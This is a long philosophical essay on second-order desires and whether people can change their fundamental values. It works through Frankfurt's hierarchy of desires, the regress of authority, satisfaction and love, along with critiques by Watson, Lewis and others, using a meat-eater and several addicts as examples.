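# Second-order desires and the regress of wanting to want: can people change what they fundamentally value?

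## What it means to want to want something

A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A woman who likes meat but wishes she did not want it has one. She may also wonder whether that wish is worth having, since it might come from real concern for animals or only from her friends' influence. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the capacity for such wishes central to the philosophy of action in 1971, when he argued that it separates persons from other creatures. Most people have wishes about their appetites and habits, but it is less clear whether anyone can change what they value most, or what they could base such a change on.

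A desire, in the sense used here, is a state of mind that disposes a person to do whatever she believes will bring a certain thing about. This is the most widely held theory, according to the entry *Desire* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009). A person can have a desire without acting on it. The meat-eater still wants a steak while she is asleep, or while she orders lentils to please a friend. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as a steak or an end to factory farming. Frankfurt's own definition, as quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, was narrower, a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt gave most weight to second-order volitions, which are desires for a certain first-order desire to move one to act. He called a creature with desires but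 no such volitions a wanton.

Desires can also be instrumental, meaning that a person wants something as a means to something else, as when the meat-eater wants her car keys so that she can get to the butcher. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his daughter to do well for her sake and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. A person's fundamental values are the final ends she holds most firmly and uses to assess her other aims. For the meat-eater, these might include her children's welfare and not causing needless suffering. She also enjoys the taste of meat for its own sake, but it is not a fundamental value because she does not use it to judge anything else.

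The meat-eater's wish to be rid of her taste for meat may be only a means to an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone woken by a drunk in the street who wants not to act on the desire to yell at him, most likely because yelling might bring rocks through the window. Lecture notes for a philosophy course at MIT mention a milder example of Jeanette Kennett's, a person who wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. One test for the meat-eater is whether she would still mind liking the smell of bacon if she could give up meat tomorrow and never find it hard. If she would not, her wish was instrumental, a way of making abstinence easier.

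If she would still mind, she may think that enjoying what an animal suffered for is itself a failure of compassion. Losing the taste would then be part of being compassionate rather than a step towards it. Philosophers call this kind of wish a realizer desire. An intrinsic desire to lose the taste, one she has purely for its own sake, is harder to imagine. This matters because the philosopher David Lewis explained valuing in terms of intrinsic second-order desires, and it is an open question how many of these there are.

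The answer also affects whether her wish is worth having. If the wish is instrumental, she can check whether losing the taste would in fact help. If it rests on a belief, it is only as sound as that belief. A commenter on the forum post *wanting to want*, by the pseudonymous writer Alicorn, makes this point about the post's main character, Larry, a gay man who wishes he were not. Larry could have a practical reason if he lived where few men were gay and could not afford to move. But the commenter argues that Larry, as the post describes him, is confused about the morality of homosexuality and does not have two genuine desires in conflict. Clearing up the confusion would remove the wish. The hard case is one where the meat-eater has her facts right and the wish expresses one of her fundamental values, but she still wonders whether she should hold that value.

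### Wanting, liking, judging good and caring

When a woman says "I wish I didn't like meat," she could be referring to several states of mind. Liking is the pleasure she takes in eating meat, while wanting is the motivation that leads her to buy it. She also has an opinion about whether eating it is good, and she may or may not care about the animals. These states usually occur together, so people often use one word for all of them, but each can occur without the others.

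The distinction between wanting and liking is the one supported by laboratory evidence. By the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too, until experiments on how animals react to tastes began to change their minds. The theory also fitted addiction badly. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and get by on smaller doses, which nobody thought was true of addiction. In other experiments, rats without working reward systems still showed pleasure at tastes.

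How much this shows about the meat-eater depends on what "wanting" means. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, Berridge and Robinson put the word in quotation marks for an urge set off by a cue, such as the smell of frying bacon, and leave them off for ordinary goal-directed desire, such as planning on Monday to have steak on Friday. Their evidence is mainly about the urge. The neuroscientist Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that even this split is basic. In his theory, the same goal explains both the work an animal does to get a reward and the emotion it has on getting it. But the everyday distinction between wanting and enjoying does not depend on who is right about dopamine, since people finish plates of food that they stopped enjoying halfway through.

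Judging something good is different from wanting it or wanting to want it. The meat-eater can think it best to eat lentils without having any desire to eat them. Her judgement may also be divided. The 2026 review *Disentangling the meat paradox* reports that many people rate meat as both good and bad. They value its taste, its nutrients and the traditions around it, but object to the animal suffering, health risks and environmental damage. This ambivalence also occurs among vegetarians and vegans, so giving up meat does not necessarily end it.

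The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring about someone as a broader pattern of acting for their welfare for its own sake, noticing what affects it, fearing for them when they are in danger and feeling relief when the danger passes. A person can sincerely judge that the suffering of pigs is bad without having any of these responses, and someone who has all of them can still want to eat bacon.

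Theories of desire differ largely over which of these elements is essential. Some define a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure, others as an appearance of goodness, and holistic theories count anything with most of the usual signs. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, illustrate the dispute with a case of Warren Quinn's. A man turns on every radio he comes across, though he does not enjoy it, has no wish to listen and sees nothing good in it. If a desire is a disposition to act, he wants to turn on radios. Quinn thought he does not want to, because he sees no good in doing it. The case seems to show that people ordinarily mean more by wanting than being moved to act, but it does not settle what else is needed. This matters in practice for the meat-eater, because a method that removed her urges might leave the pleasure, and one that changed her opinion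 might leave both.

### Three questions about changing a desire

People who ask whether the meat-eater can change what she wants may mean whether desires change at all, whether she can change one by deciding to, or whether she has a standpoint of her own from which to change it, and these questions can have different answers.

That desires change looks obvious, but some apparent changes are only changes of belief. A model that Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on preferences, makes the difference exact. Let *u*(*w*) be the value the meat-eater gives to each way *w* that the world might be, and let *P* be her probabilities. How desirable she finds a prospect *X* is then the average of *u* over all the ways *X* could come true, weighted by how likely each is given *X*:

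*U*(*X*) = Σ *u*(*w*) × *P*(*w* | *X*)

When a person learns a fact *A*, the new desirability of *X* is the desirability that *X* and *A* together had before. Suppose *X* is eating pork and *A* is the fact that the pigs suffered. After learning *A*, she rates eating pork as low as she had already rated eating pork from pigs that suffered. She wants it less, but *u*, which represents what ultimately matters to her, has not changed.

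The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in the same year that much apparent preference change is like this. They explained addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising by stable preferences together with changes in prices and income. Their account is a useful caution against assuming too readily that someone has new values, but it has difficulty explaining every change. Appetites shift with blood sugar, hormones and age, whatever the person believes. Shakespeare's Benedick says that a man may love a meat in his youth and be unable to stand it when he is old. Some final ends must also arise within a lifetime, since nobody is born wanting a particular ice hockey team to win. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (2022) describes an experiment in which people became less willing to eat meat after researchers paired pictures of it with disgusting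 ones, although they had learned no new fact about meat. The same treatment had no effect for vegetables or drinks. However, the experiment measured willingness to eat, which is closer to wanting than to liking, and a change in appetite is very different from a change in fundamental values.

The meat-eater can stop eating meat at will, but she cannot stop wanting it just by deciding to. She can take steps that may work in time, such as keeping meat out of the house or putting herself through something like the disgust experiment. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubted that this produces real desires. He imagined a car salesman who, to be better at his job, makes himself like the useless extras that his firm sells with its cars. When the firm lays him off and offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to like them and does not act on the liking. Millgram concluded that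 it was never a genuine desire, because a genuine desire comes with commitments about the reasons behind it. The objection is strongest when the motive is as thin as the salesman's. If the meat-eater trains away her taste for meat out of concern for animals, remembering why she did it gives her no reason to disregard the result.

That reply assumes that the concern is her own. The MIT notes describe two cases. In one, a person pays a hypnotist to remove the desire for cigarettes, and acting on the new desire still seems free. In the other, the hypnotist implants a second-order desire. Suppose that while the meat-eater slept, someone had implanted her wish to stop wanting meat. Even if she then decided to change her desire and fully succeeded, it would be doubtful whether she had changed herself or had finished someone else's work. The doubt is about what philosophers call identification,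 which is whatever makes a desire count as the person's own and not as a force acting on her.

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that people do not always see a person's second-order desire as the one that is her own. When told about Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not, many people identify her true self with the wish. Knobe's explanation is that they think the wish is good, and that its being second-order has little to do with it. People could be wrong about what belongs to the true self, but their judgments weaken some of the intuitive support for ranking desires by their order. "Her own" is also ambiguous. On rereading Frankfurt, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed that over twenty-five years Frankfurt had shifted from asking which desires belong to a person, as a condition of judging her morally, to describing an ideal of psychic health.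 The meat-eater might be answerable for her appetite and still not be at peace with it.

### Two regresses

The meat-eater's wish to lose her appetite for meat is itself a desire, so she can ask why it should count for more than the appetite. If she answers that she wants to have the wish, she has introduced a third-order desire, which also needs support. This is the regress of authority, in which each higher-order desire seems to need a still higher one to give it authority.

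Suppose a person is choosing whether animal welfare will be one of her fundamental values. She has to choose by some standard, and that standard will be a value she already has. She either chose that value by an earlier one or did not choose it at all. This is the regress of origin, in which choosing one's values requires earlier values that must themselves have come from somewhere.

Knowing where all her values came from would not tell the meat-eater which of them should prevail, so an answer to the second regress need not answer the first. The main views of where values come from differ on where the chain stops. Frankfurt came to think that it stops at love, so her wish has authority if it comes from something she cannot help caring about. Others think it stops at her judgement of what is good, which is not a further desire and so does not need one behind it. A third group thinks it stops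 at a commitment, either a settled policy about which desires to count as reasons or an identity she would betray by acting otherwise. Defenders of choice hold that reasons sometimes do not settle what to value, and that she can then make a value hers by choosing to commit to it. Galen Strawson argues that wherever the chain stops, her choice of that stopping place would depend on something she did not choose, so nobody ultimately chooses their values. On the learning view, she can gradually come to value something by trying to appreciate it before she fully grasps it. And if desire is a product of reward learning, her final ends developed from what her brain learned to associate with earlier satisfactions, mostly before she had any wishes about those ends.

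## Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires and the regress it faces

Frankfurt began *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) by objecting to how the British philosopher Peter Strawson used the word "person". Strawson applied it to anything with both mental and bodily properties, which would make a cat a person. Frankfurt wanted to reserve the word for creatures with the features that people find most important and most troubling in themselves. He thought other species could have these features, and said the features would interest us just as much if they did. But as far as he could tell, humans are the only animals that want their own desires to be different.

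### Wanting a desire and wanting it to win

Frankfurt used "will" narrowly to mean the desire that moves a person to act, or that would move her if she acted, so most of her desires are not part of her will. Her will can also differ from her intentions. She can fully intend to get up at six and then stay in bed because her desire to sleep is stronger.

"I want to want it" can then mean two things. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to feel drawn towards the drug, not just to have the sensations that go with craving. But he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly make sure he cannot get any once the craving starts. If someone gave him the drug today, it might satisfy no desire he has. His second-order desire has no bearing on what he wants his will to be.

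Unlike the doctor, a man who wants to be driven by his desire to concentrate on his work must already want to concentrate. (Frankfurt allowed for odd exceptions, such as an admirer who wants to be driven by whatever drives his hero, without knowing what that is.) The man gets what he wants only if he acts on his desire to concentrate when he sits down at his desk. His wish is a second-order volition, which Frankfurt considered essential to being a person. A creature whose only second-order desires were like the doctor's would be a wanton.

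### Who counts as a person

Wantons include all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. Most adults also act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can plan, put off a pleasure and work out the best way to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its inclinations is strongest. On this account, being a person still requires reason, because without it nobody could become critically aware of her own will.

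In a footnote, Frankfurt admitted that it was "somewhat arbitrary" to withhold the word "person" from creatures with second-order desires but no second-order volitions. He thought such creatures differ a great deal from brute animals, and that for some purposes it would be better to call them persons. He withheld the word largely because that made his other points easier to state.

The admission matters because calling something a person usually implies, morally, that there are things nobody may do to it. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, adds old people with dementia and people with severe mental disabilities to Frankfurt's list of wantons. A woman with advanced dementia may have no view about which of her desires should move her. She can still be in pain, or frightened, or glad that her son has come, and it is wrong to hurt her for much the same reasons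 as before she fell ill. The meat-eater would make a similar point about pigs. On this objection, moral standing does not depend on having second-order volitions.

The objection seems right, but it barely weakens the theory. Frankfurt was trying to identify the creatures for whom the freedom of their own will can be a problem, and his argument doesn't require that only these creatures matter. Second-order volitions may explain why some particular wrongs are possible, but this doesn't imply that wantons have no standing. For example, someone who forces a drink on a recovering alcoholic overrides the alcoholic's own view of which desire to act on, and nobody can do that to a creature with no such view.

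### Three addicts and the freedom of the will

Frankfurt illustrated the difference between persons and wantons with two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Through this volition he identifies himself with the desire to abstain and withdraws from the desire for the drug. He can therefore say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own, although the craving is literally as much his desire as any other.

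The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, perhaps because of conditioning. He will be partly frustrated whichever he acts on, but he has no stake in the result. Frankfurt would not call him neutral, because a neutral party regards both sides as equally acceptable and the wanton has never considered the matter.

Frankfurt bases his account of free will on this hierarchy. Freedom of action is, roughly, being free to do what one wants. By analogy, freedom of the will is being free to have the will one wants. Each can occur without the other. An animal may be free to run in any direction but have no free will, while a person who has unknowingly lost some freedom of action can still form her will as freely as before. The unwilling addict's will is not free, because it is not the will he wants. The wanton's will is not free either, because he has no preference about what his will should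 be.

Frankfurt then added a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would do whatever he could to bring it back. He would take the drug whether or not he wanted to act on the craving, so his will is not free. But Frankfurt held that he takes it "freely and of his own free will" and may be morally responsible for doing so, since the craving moves him to act both because he is physically addicted and because he wants it to.

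It is not obvious how someone can act of his own free will when his will is not free. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds two conceptions of freedom in Frankfurt's work. The stronger requires that a person have the will she wants and could have had a different one, while the weaker requires only that she have the will she wants. The willing addict is free only in the weaker sense. Frankfurt kept the phrase "freedom of the will" for the stronger conception, but Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later work relied more and more on the weaker one.

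Frankfurt's examples of the three addicts leave open why a volition should settle which desire is a person's own. He called volitions evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and did not say that they are wise or moral. He allowed that a person can form them on a whim, with no serious thought about what is at stake. If the unwilling addict's volition could be formed this way, its authority over his craving needs some other explanation.

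### The regress of authority

A desire has authority, in the sense that matters here, when it counts as what the person herself stands for. The regress of authority can be laid out like this:

1. Having a desire is not enough to give it authority. The unwilling addict has his craving, and it does not represent where he stands.
2. A desire gets authority only from a desire of the next order up that supports it.
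3. A desire can give authority to another only if it has authority itself.
4. So a first-order desire has authority only if a second-order desire with authority supports it, which in turn needs a third-order desire with authority, and so on without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of higher and higher desires.
6. So none of a person's desires has authority.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, because the unwilling addict seems to be on one side of his conflict. Rejecting step 5 will not help. Peeters considers accepting an infinite series, as some philosophers do for reasons for belief, but replies that a person who kept ascending would lose track of what she wants. Also, if each desire gets its authority only from the one above, adding more desires, even infinitely many, does not explain how any of them came to have authority.

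Chen (2024) presents the choice as a trilemma in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*. Frankfurt can accept the regress, stop it at an arbitrary point, or admit that something besides the order of a desire gives it authority, in which case his hierarchy is incomplete. The last option means giving up step 2, and each of Frankfurt's own answers is a version of it.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked whether one can also be a wanton about one's second-order desires. Suppose the meat-eater wants to lose her appetite for meat but also wants to keep it, because sharing her grandmother's recipes is part of who she is. She would be a wanton about these second-order desires if she did not care which one won. Watson argued that second-order desires are still desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds contenders, and a third-order desire would add another.

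Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order of events wrong. People do not usually begin by inspecting their desires and choosing which to back. They ask what is worth doing, and a person who concludes that she should stop eating meat will, for the same reasons, want her desire to stop to be the effective one. The volition is then a by-product of a view about animals. The unwilling addict supports this. Presumably he wants to be rid of his craving because he cares about his health or his family. If he stopped caring about everything that the drug was ruining, it would be strange for the wish to remain, and stranger for it to keep its authority. (Watson's own proposal, that a person's standpoint consists of her values, is one of the theories that rest authority on judgement.)

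Knobe describes a case designed to keep the goodness of the desire from influencing people's judgments. A student is strongly drawn to one subject, but whenever she reflects she concludes that she should study another, and she wants to stop wanting the first. According to Knobe, most people see her attraction to the first subject as coming more from her true self. This challenges the view that the second-order desire is obviously the one that is hers, though the evidence concerns how onlookers see her. Frankfurt could reply that she might identify with her considered plan even if her friends thought it a mistake.

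### A commitment that resounds

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and tiredness prevent someone from refusing to identify with any of her desires until she has formed a desire of the next higher order. He thought that doing this would destroy her as a person. An unresolved conflict among her second-order desires could do the same, either by paralysing her or by leaving her will to operate without her participation.

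Frankfurt answered that a person can identify *decisively* with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a man may want, without conflict or reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to have that volition, he can properly say that the question does not arise. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we say that the commitment implicitly creates an endless series of higher-order desires or that there is no longer any point in asking about them.

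This is partly true to life. A father who wants his love for his children to guide what he does would be baffled if someone asked whether he wanted to want that. But a question can also fail to arise for bad reasons. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider higher orders of desire, it is arbitrary, and if it means more, the commitment ends the regress rather than the hierarchy of desires. He added that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as giving up meat, without any desire about their desires.

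Adrian Piper objects in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that a person cannot simply decide whether any questions remain about something. If the man's devotion to his work came from a fear of his father that he has never examined, a friend could reasonably raise it, however decisive the man was. His lack of energy or interest in going further gives no authority to the desire at which he stopped. So Frankfurt's 1971 answer describes what it is like to be untroubled by the regress, but does not show that the untroubled person is entitled to be. Frankfurt later called his wording here terribly obscure, though he did not accept that the stop was arbitrary.

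### Deciding to stop, as when checking a sum

In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt tried to show how a person can have a good reason to stop the regress of higher-order desires. He compared this to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the answer for ever, since each check is itself a calculation that might contain a mistake. But he can adopt the answer without reservation because his results agree and he believes that no further accurate inquiry would change his mind, and not just because he is bored. Frankfurt thought that a person who decides in favour of a desire can be in the same position. On his view, the person's decision makes the desire fully his own, and in that sense he makes himself who he is.

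This is an improvement, because the stopping point now depends on something other than a refusal to continue. But the comparison fits badly where two desires conflict, as Holton (2009) observes in *Identification*. When desires compete only for time, as when someone wants to see a film and to play football, he can satisfy one after the other. Scheduling cannot help a son who both loves and hates his father. Frankfurt held that by deciding for the love, the son makes the hatred an "outlaw". He may still feel it, but the conflict is now between him and the hatred rather than within him. This explanation no longer relies on the hierarchy of desires because, as Holton points out, Frankfurt does not explain the decision in terms of desires or say what it consists of.

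Deciding also doesn't guarantee a consistent set of desires. Holton gives the example of someone who decides for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. If each losing desire is banished for good, the one that survives depends on which pair he considers first, which is exactly the kind of arbitrariness Frankfurt wanted to avoid. Starting with A and B would leave him with C, while starting with B and C would leave him with A.

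The sum also differs from the desires because it has a right answer, and agreement between several checks is good evidence of having found it. A person who has no doubt about what she wants may have examined her reasons and found them sound, or she may not have examined them. Chen makes a similar point with someone who decides wholeheartedly to act on a desire and, when asked why, says that he just feels like it. Frankfurt could not rule out such a case, because he held that people can identify with a desire for no reason. He did concede that "there remains an element of arbitrariness", but his grounds were that anyone can misapply any principle, and the man in Chen's example has no principle to misapply.

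People can also make decisions with which they do not identify, as Rostbøll notes, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman. A woman may agree to host another family Christmas and realise on the way home that she decided out of habit, and that the decision hardly feels like hers. If a decision can be alien in this way, something has to make it hers, and the question about authority arises again.

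Disowning a desire may also do a person no good. Peeters reports that the philosopher David Velleman compared Frankfurt's remedy to the case of Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the man became ill from trying to dissociate himself from the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that the patient had repressed his hatred, pushing it out of consciousness, while someone who rejects a desire in Frankfurt's sense can remain fully aware of it. This answer is fair but incomplete, because a person who says of his own jealousy "that isn't me" may well be describing who he would like to be rather than who he is.

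### Satisfaction, and how it differs from giving up

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt stopped looking for an act that ends the series. He now said that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that supports it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of her whole psychology in which she has no tendency to change her condition. It does not require her to believe that things are satisfactory, to approve of them or to decide to leave them alone. If it did, someone could ask whether she was satisfied with that belief, approval or decision, and the regress would start again. Because satisfaction is the absence of a tendency to change, it needs no further support.

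This stops the regress. It also avoids the kind of arbitrariness found in the earlier answers, because the person is in fact at rest and does not choose a point at which to stop. The meat-eater who wants to lose her appetite for meat, and has no inclination to be rid of that wish, does not have to rule out third-order questions.

The drawback is that the satisfied person now does nothing at all. Rostbøll argues that she looks a lot like a wanton. Frankfurt had written that the wanton does not care about his will, and he later wrote that a satisfied person may know that she could improve her condition without any net loss and simply not care to. She clearly differs from the wanton in having a second-order volition, but Watson's question was about her attitude to that volition, and in that attitude she still resembles the wanton.

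Frankfurt argued in his defence that the absence of any wish for change must be reflective, meaning that it must come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll asks how that is possible if she adopts no attitude to her own state. In 1987 Frankfurt himself had said he could not see how to account for this kind of self-awareness without a hierarchy.

One reply on Frankfurt's behalf is that the evaluation only has to explain why a person is at rest, without being a further part of being at rest. She may look over her life, find nothing she wants to change and then stop thinking about it. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the account rely heavily on the evaluation, as becomes clear when someone is at rest for the wrong reason.

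Suppose the meat-eater tried for fifteen years to lose her taste for meat and then stopped trying. From the outside, she may look the same as a woman who is at peace with hers, but they would probably respond differently to a harmless pill that removed the taste. The resigned woman would take it, so she still has a tendency to change, and Frankfurt can say that she was never satisfied. Ordinary resignation is therefore not a counterexample to his definition, although it may be hard to distinguish from satisfaction in practice.

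Depression is a harder case. Peeters, again following Velleman, points out that a depressed person may have no tendency to change anything because a psychic force that most people would regard as alien has drained her will. She might leave the pill on the table. If satisfaction is only the absence of an inclination to change things, she is satisfied. Frankfurt can exclude her by saying that her inertia does not come from her evaluation of how things are. But then the evaluation separates the satisfied woman from the depressed one, and its soundness matters too, since depressed people do evaluate their lives and often conclude that nothing is worth changing. Because an evaluation can be distorted, one can question its authority.

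*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a sympathetic reappraisal, suggests that critics who ask for a moral or rational foundation have missed Frankfurt's aim, which was to describe how a person avoids being passive about what she cares about. This is a fair account of his intention, but it makes the depressed woman a more serious problem for him, because she is extremely passive. Frankfurt later looked for the missing authority in love, which a person does not choose but also does not experience as alien.

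### Harmony by giving up the wish

If free will is having the will one wants, an unwilling addict can get it either by overcoming the craving or by ceasing to mind it. Both end the conflict between his first-order and second-order desires, but most people would say that in the second case he had given in to the addiction.

Frankfurt's 1971 account partly guarded against this. He wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will by securing the conformity of her will to her volitions, which suggests that her will is what should change. He also said that she lacks this freedom if the two match only by happy chance. On that account, the willing addict's will was not free. This safeguard became much weaker once Frankfurt emphasized satisfaction, since a person can be satisfied however she came to be so.

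Rostbøll imagines a willing addict who believes he takes drugs purely because he wants to, when he has actually adapted his higher desire to a craving he could not resist. The political theorist Jon Elster described something similar, called sour grapes, where people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have. But Elster treated addiction separately because the drug itself plays such a large part in it. Rostbøll argues against Frankfurt using a distinction from Frankfurt's own earlier paper on responsibility, between doing something *only because* one could not do otherwise and doing something unavoidable that one would have done anyway. An addict who welcomes his craving might be in either position, and the harmony between his desires does not show which.

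To tell them apart, Rostbøll borrows conditions from the philosopher Richard Double. They include knowing one's own motives, being willing to examine them critically, reasoning competently and having the power to act on the result. One of his examples is an addict who knows that the drug will shorten his life and wants a long life more than he wants the drug, yet concludes that he endorses his addiction. He may feel no conflict, but he is mistaken about what follows from his own desires.

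The same distinction applies to milder cases. The meat-eater might stop wishing to lose her taste for meat because she has visited the farm and no longer thinks the animals suffer, or because failing at it every week was making her miserable. Her desires would be equally harmonious either way, but only in the first case has she learned something that bears on whether the wish was worth having. The second change may still be good for her, but her misery is a reason to be kinder to herself and doesn't settle whether the animals suffer. Conditions like Double's concern how well a person understands and reasons, so they move the theory further from the idea that a desire's authority comes from its order.

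### Lewis on valuing

David Lewis used second-order desires for a more modest purpose. He wanted to explain what valuing is, whereas Frankfurt wanted to know which desires are a person's own. Lewis identified valuing something with desiring to desire it. *Frankfurt II*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, notes that this identification would bring Watson's view close to Frankfurt's again. Watson said that a person is free when she can bring her desires into line with what she values, and if valuing is a second-order desire, that is nearly what Frankfurt had said.

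The definition gives the right result for the unwilling addict, who desires the drug but does not want to desire it, and so does not value it. The doctor is a harder case, because he does want to desire the drug but surely does not value it. Lewis can say that the doctor wants the craving only as a means to helping his patients, and that valuing requires wanting the desire for its own sake. But someone who was curious about addiction for its own sake would have an intrinsic desire to desire heroin, and it would still be odd to say that he valued heroin. Frankfurt could exclude this person because he has only a second-order desire to have the craving, not a second-order volition, which would require wanting the craving to move him to act.

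Lewis's definition gives a good reason to stop at the second order. If valuing something is desiring to desire it, then desiring to desire to desire it is wanting to value it, which is different from valuing it. Suppose the meat-eater values the welfare of animals but sometimes wishes she did not, because family dinners would be easier. If her highest desires determined her values, this third-order wish would mean that she did not value the welfare of animals, when in fact she does.

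This determines what she values but does not show that she is right to value it. To address that, Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) counts something as a value just when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then had to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. If the meat-eater would still care about animals under those conditions, she is right to care about them for that reason, and a third-order wish for easier dinners does not change that.

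## Values as what a person cannot help loving

Frankfurt's account of satisfaction explained how the regress of higher-order desires can stop, but not why the desires at which it stops should have any authority. In his two Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2004), he answered that a person's final ends come from what she loves, and that she does not choose what she loves. He even held that practical reason gets its authority from love.

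### Caring and loving

Frankfurt defines caring about something as wanting to go on wanting it, at least until one has got it. Someone with nothing to do may feel like flicking a crumb off the table, and willingly act on the feeling, without caring about the crumb in this sense. In Frankfurt's terms she wills freely, since nothing in her opposes the desire that moves her, but she would not mind if the desire vanished before she acted on it. A woman who cares about learning the cello will regard a month without any wish to play as a lapse, and she will try to revive the wish.

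In the 1971 account, second-order desires determined which desire a person wanted to act on at a given moment. When she cares about something, they give her will some continuity over time, because she helps determine which of her desires last.

Frankfurt uses "love" for a kind of caring, and sets aside romance, infatuation and dependency. To love something in his sense is to be concerned for its existence and its good, for its own sake and not by choice. The lover would not accept a substitute, just as a father who loses his daughter would not be consoled by the offer of a similar child. The lover also takes the interests of what she loves as her own, so she suffers when it is harmed. People can love a tradition or a moral ideal in this way, as well as another person.

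Frankfurt accepts that people can love something because they see value in it, but denies that love requires this. Children are usually valuable to their parents because their parents love them, rather than the other way round, and some parents love children in whom they can see no particular merit. So love has causes but does not need reasons, though it does create them. A father who loves his daughter and sees that she needs a lift to the hospital does not have to work out whether this is a reason to drive her.

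Frankfurt says the same about staying alive. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that people's projects give them a reason to go on living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of seriously depressed people. Most people go on living as a matter of course, and look for worthwhile projects because they are going to be alive anyway and would rather not be bored. Their love of living, presumably a product of natural selection, is not based on reasons, yet it gives them reasons in every part of their lives.

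### What a person cannot bring herself to do

David Hume held that it is not unreasonable to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that the preference involves no logical mistake, but he says that anyone who had it would be crazy, and that the fault would lie in the person's will. A sane person does not need to weigh the world against her finger, and if she did, something would already be wrong with her.

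Frankfurt calls an act *unthinkable* when a person has the strength and skill to do it but cannot bring herself to, sometimes even when she believes she ought to. A woman may conclude that her father would be better off in a nursing home and then find that she cannot sign the admission form. Frankfurt calls this kind of limit *volitional necessity*. Love involves two such necessities, because the lover cannot help loving and therefore cannot help treating the good of what she loves as a strong reason to act.

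For Frankfurt, neither the addict nor the lover can help being moved, but the addict submits unwillingly to a force from outside his will, while the lover wholeheartedly endorses the force that moves her. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, shows that this is demanding, because the lover must endorse the limit on her will and also be unable to help endorsing it. A mother who cannot abandon her child also cannot seriously intend to become someone who could.

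The willing addict from Frankfurt's 1971 paper, who is delighted with his craving, is harder to distinguish from the lover. Even if he cannot help being delighted, he probably wants the drug for what it does to him, whereas love is a concern for the good of its object, and heroin has no good of its own. This difference rules out the addict, but not a woman who is devoted to a cult leader without reservation and for his own sake. By Frankfurt's definition she loves him, and her love has as much authority for her as a mother's love has for the mother.

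### Why the inquiry has to start from love

Frankfurt argues that the meat-eater could not work out what she ought to care about if she set aside everything she already cares about. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since nearly everything makes some trivial difference. To find out whether giving up meat is important, she would have to know whether it is important that fewer pigs suffer, which depends in turn on whether the difference that makes is important. If judgements of importance could rest only on other judgements of importance, she would never reach the end of them. Frankfurt concludes that they rest on what people actually care about, so she must answer the factual question of what she does care about before she can answer what she should care about.

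This regress argument is much like the one that critics used against Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, but here he uses it against philosophers who believe that some things are important in themselves. They can reply that the regress stops at something that matters whether or not anyone cares about it, such as an animal's agony. Frankfurt also has to stop the regress somewhere, and he stops it at love. His best defence is that a wholehearted lover has no position from which to doubt her love, because any doubt would have to draw on something else she cares about. He compares his argument to that of Descartes, who could not rely on his reasoning until he was confident in the ideas he could not help accepting.

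The argument shows that nobody can question all of her cares at once, but it is less clear that it shows anything about questioning them one at a time. Moran (2007) makes this objection to a similar argument in Frankfurt's 2004 book, in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*. An inquiry into how to live has to begin with what a person already cares about, just as an inquiry into nature has to begin with what people already believe. Starting there begs the question only if the person cannot revise her starting point along the way. Moran adds that reasons for caring need not be proofs. A man asked why he cares so much about his work can describe what he finds in it, which may make sense of his caring without obliging anyone else to share it.

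Frankfurt denies that values are whatever each person likes, even if importance depends on caring. What a person loves is a fact about her will, and she can't change it by deciding to. He therefore calls it objective, meaning that it is outside her voluntary control, though not outside her mind. He thinks this also explains why moral truths seem necessary. People feel they have no choice about them, and mistakenly place the source of that feeling in the world rather than in themselves.

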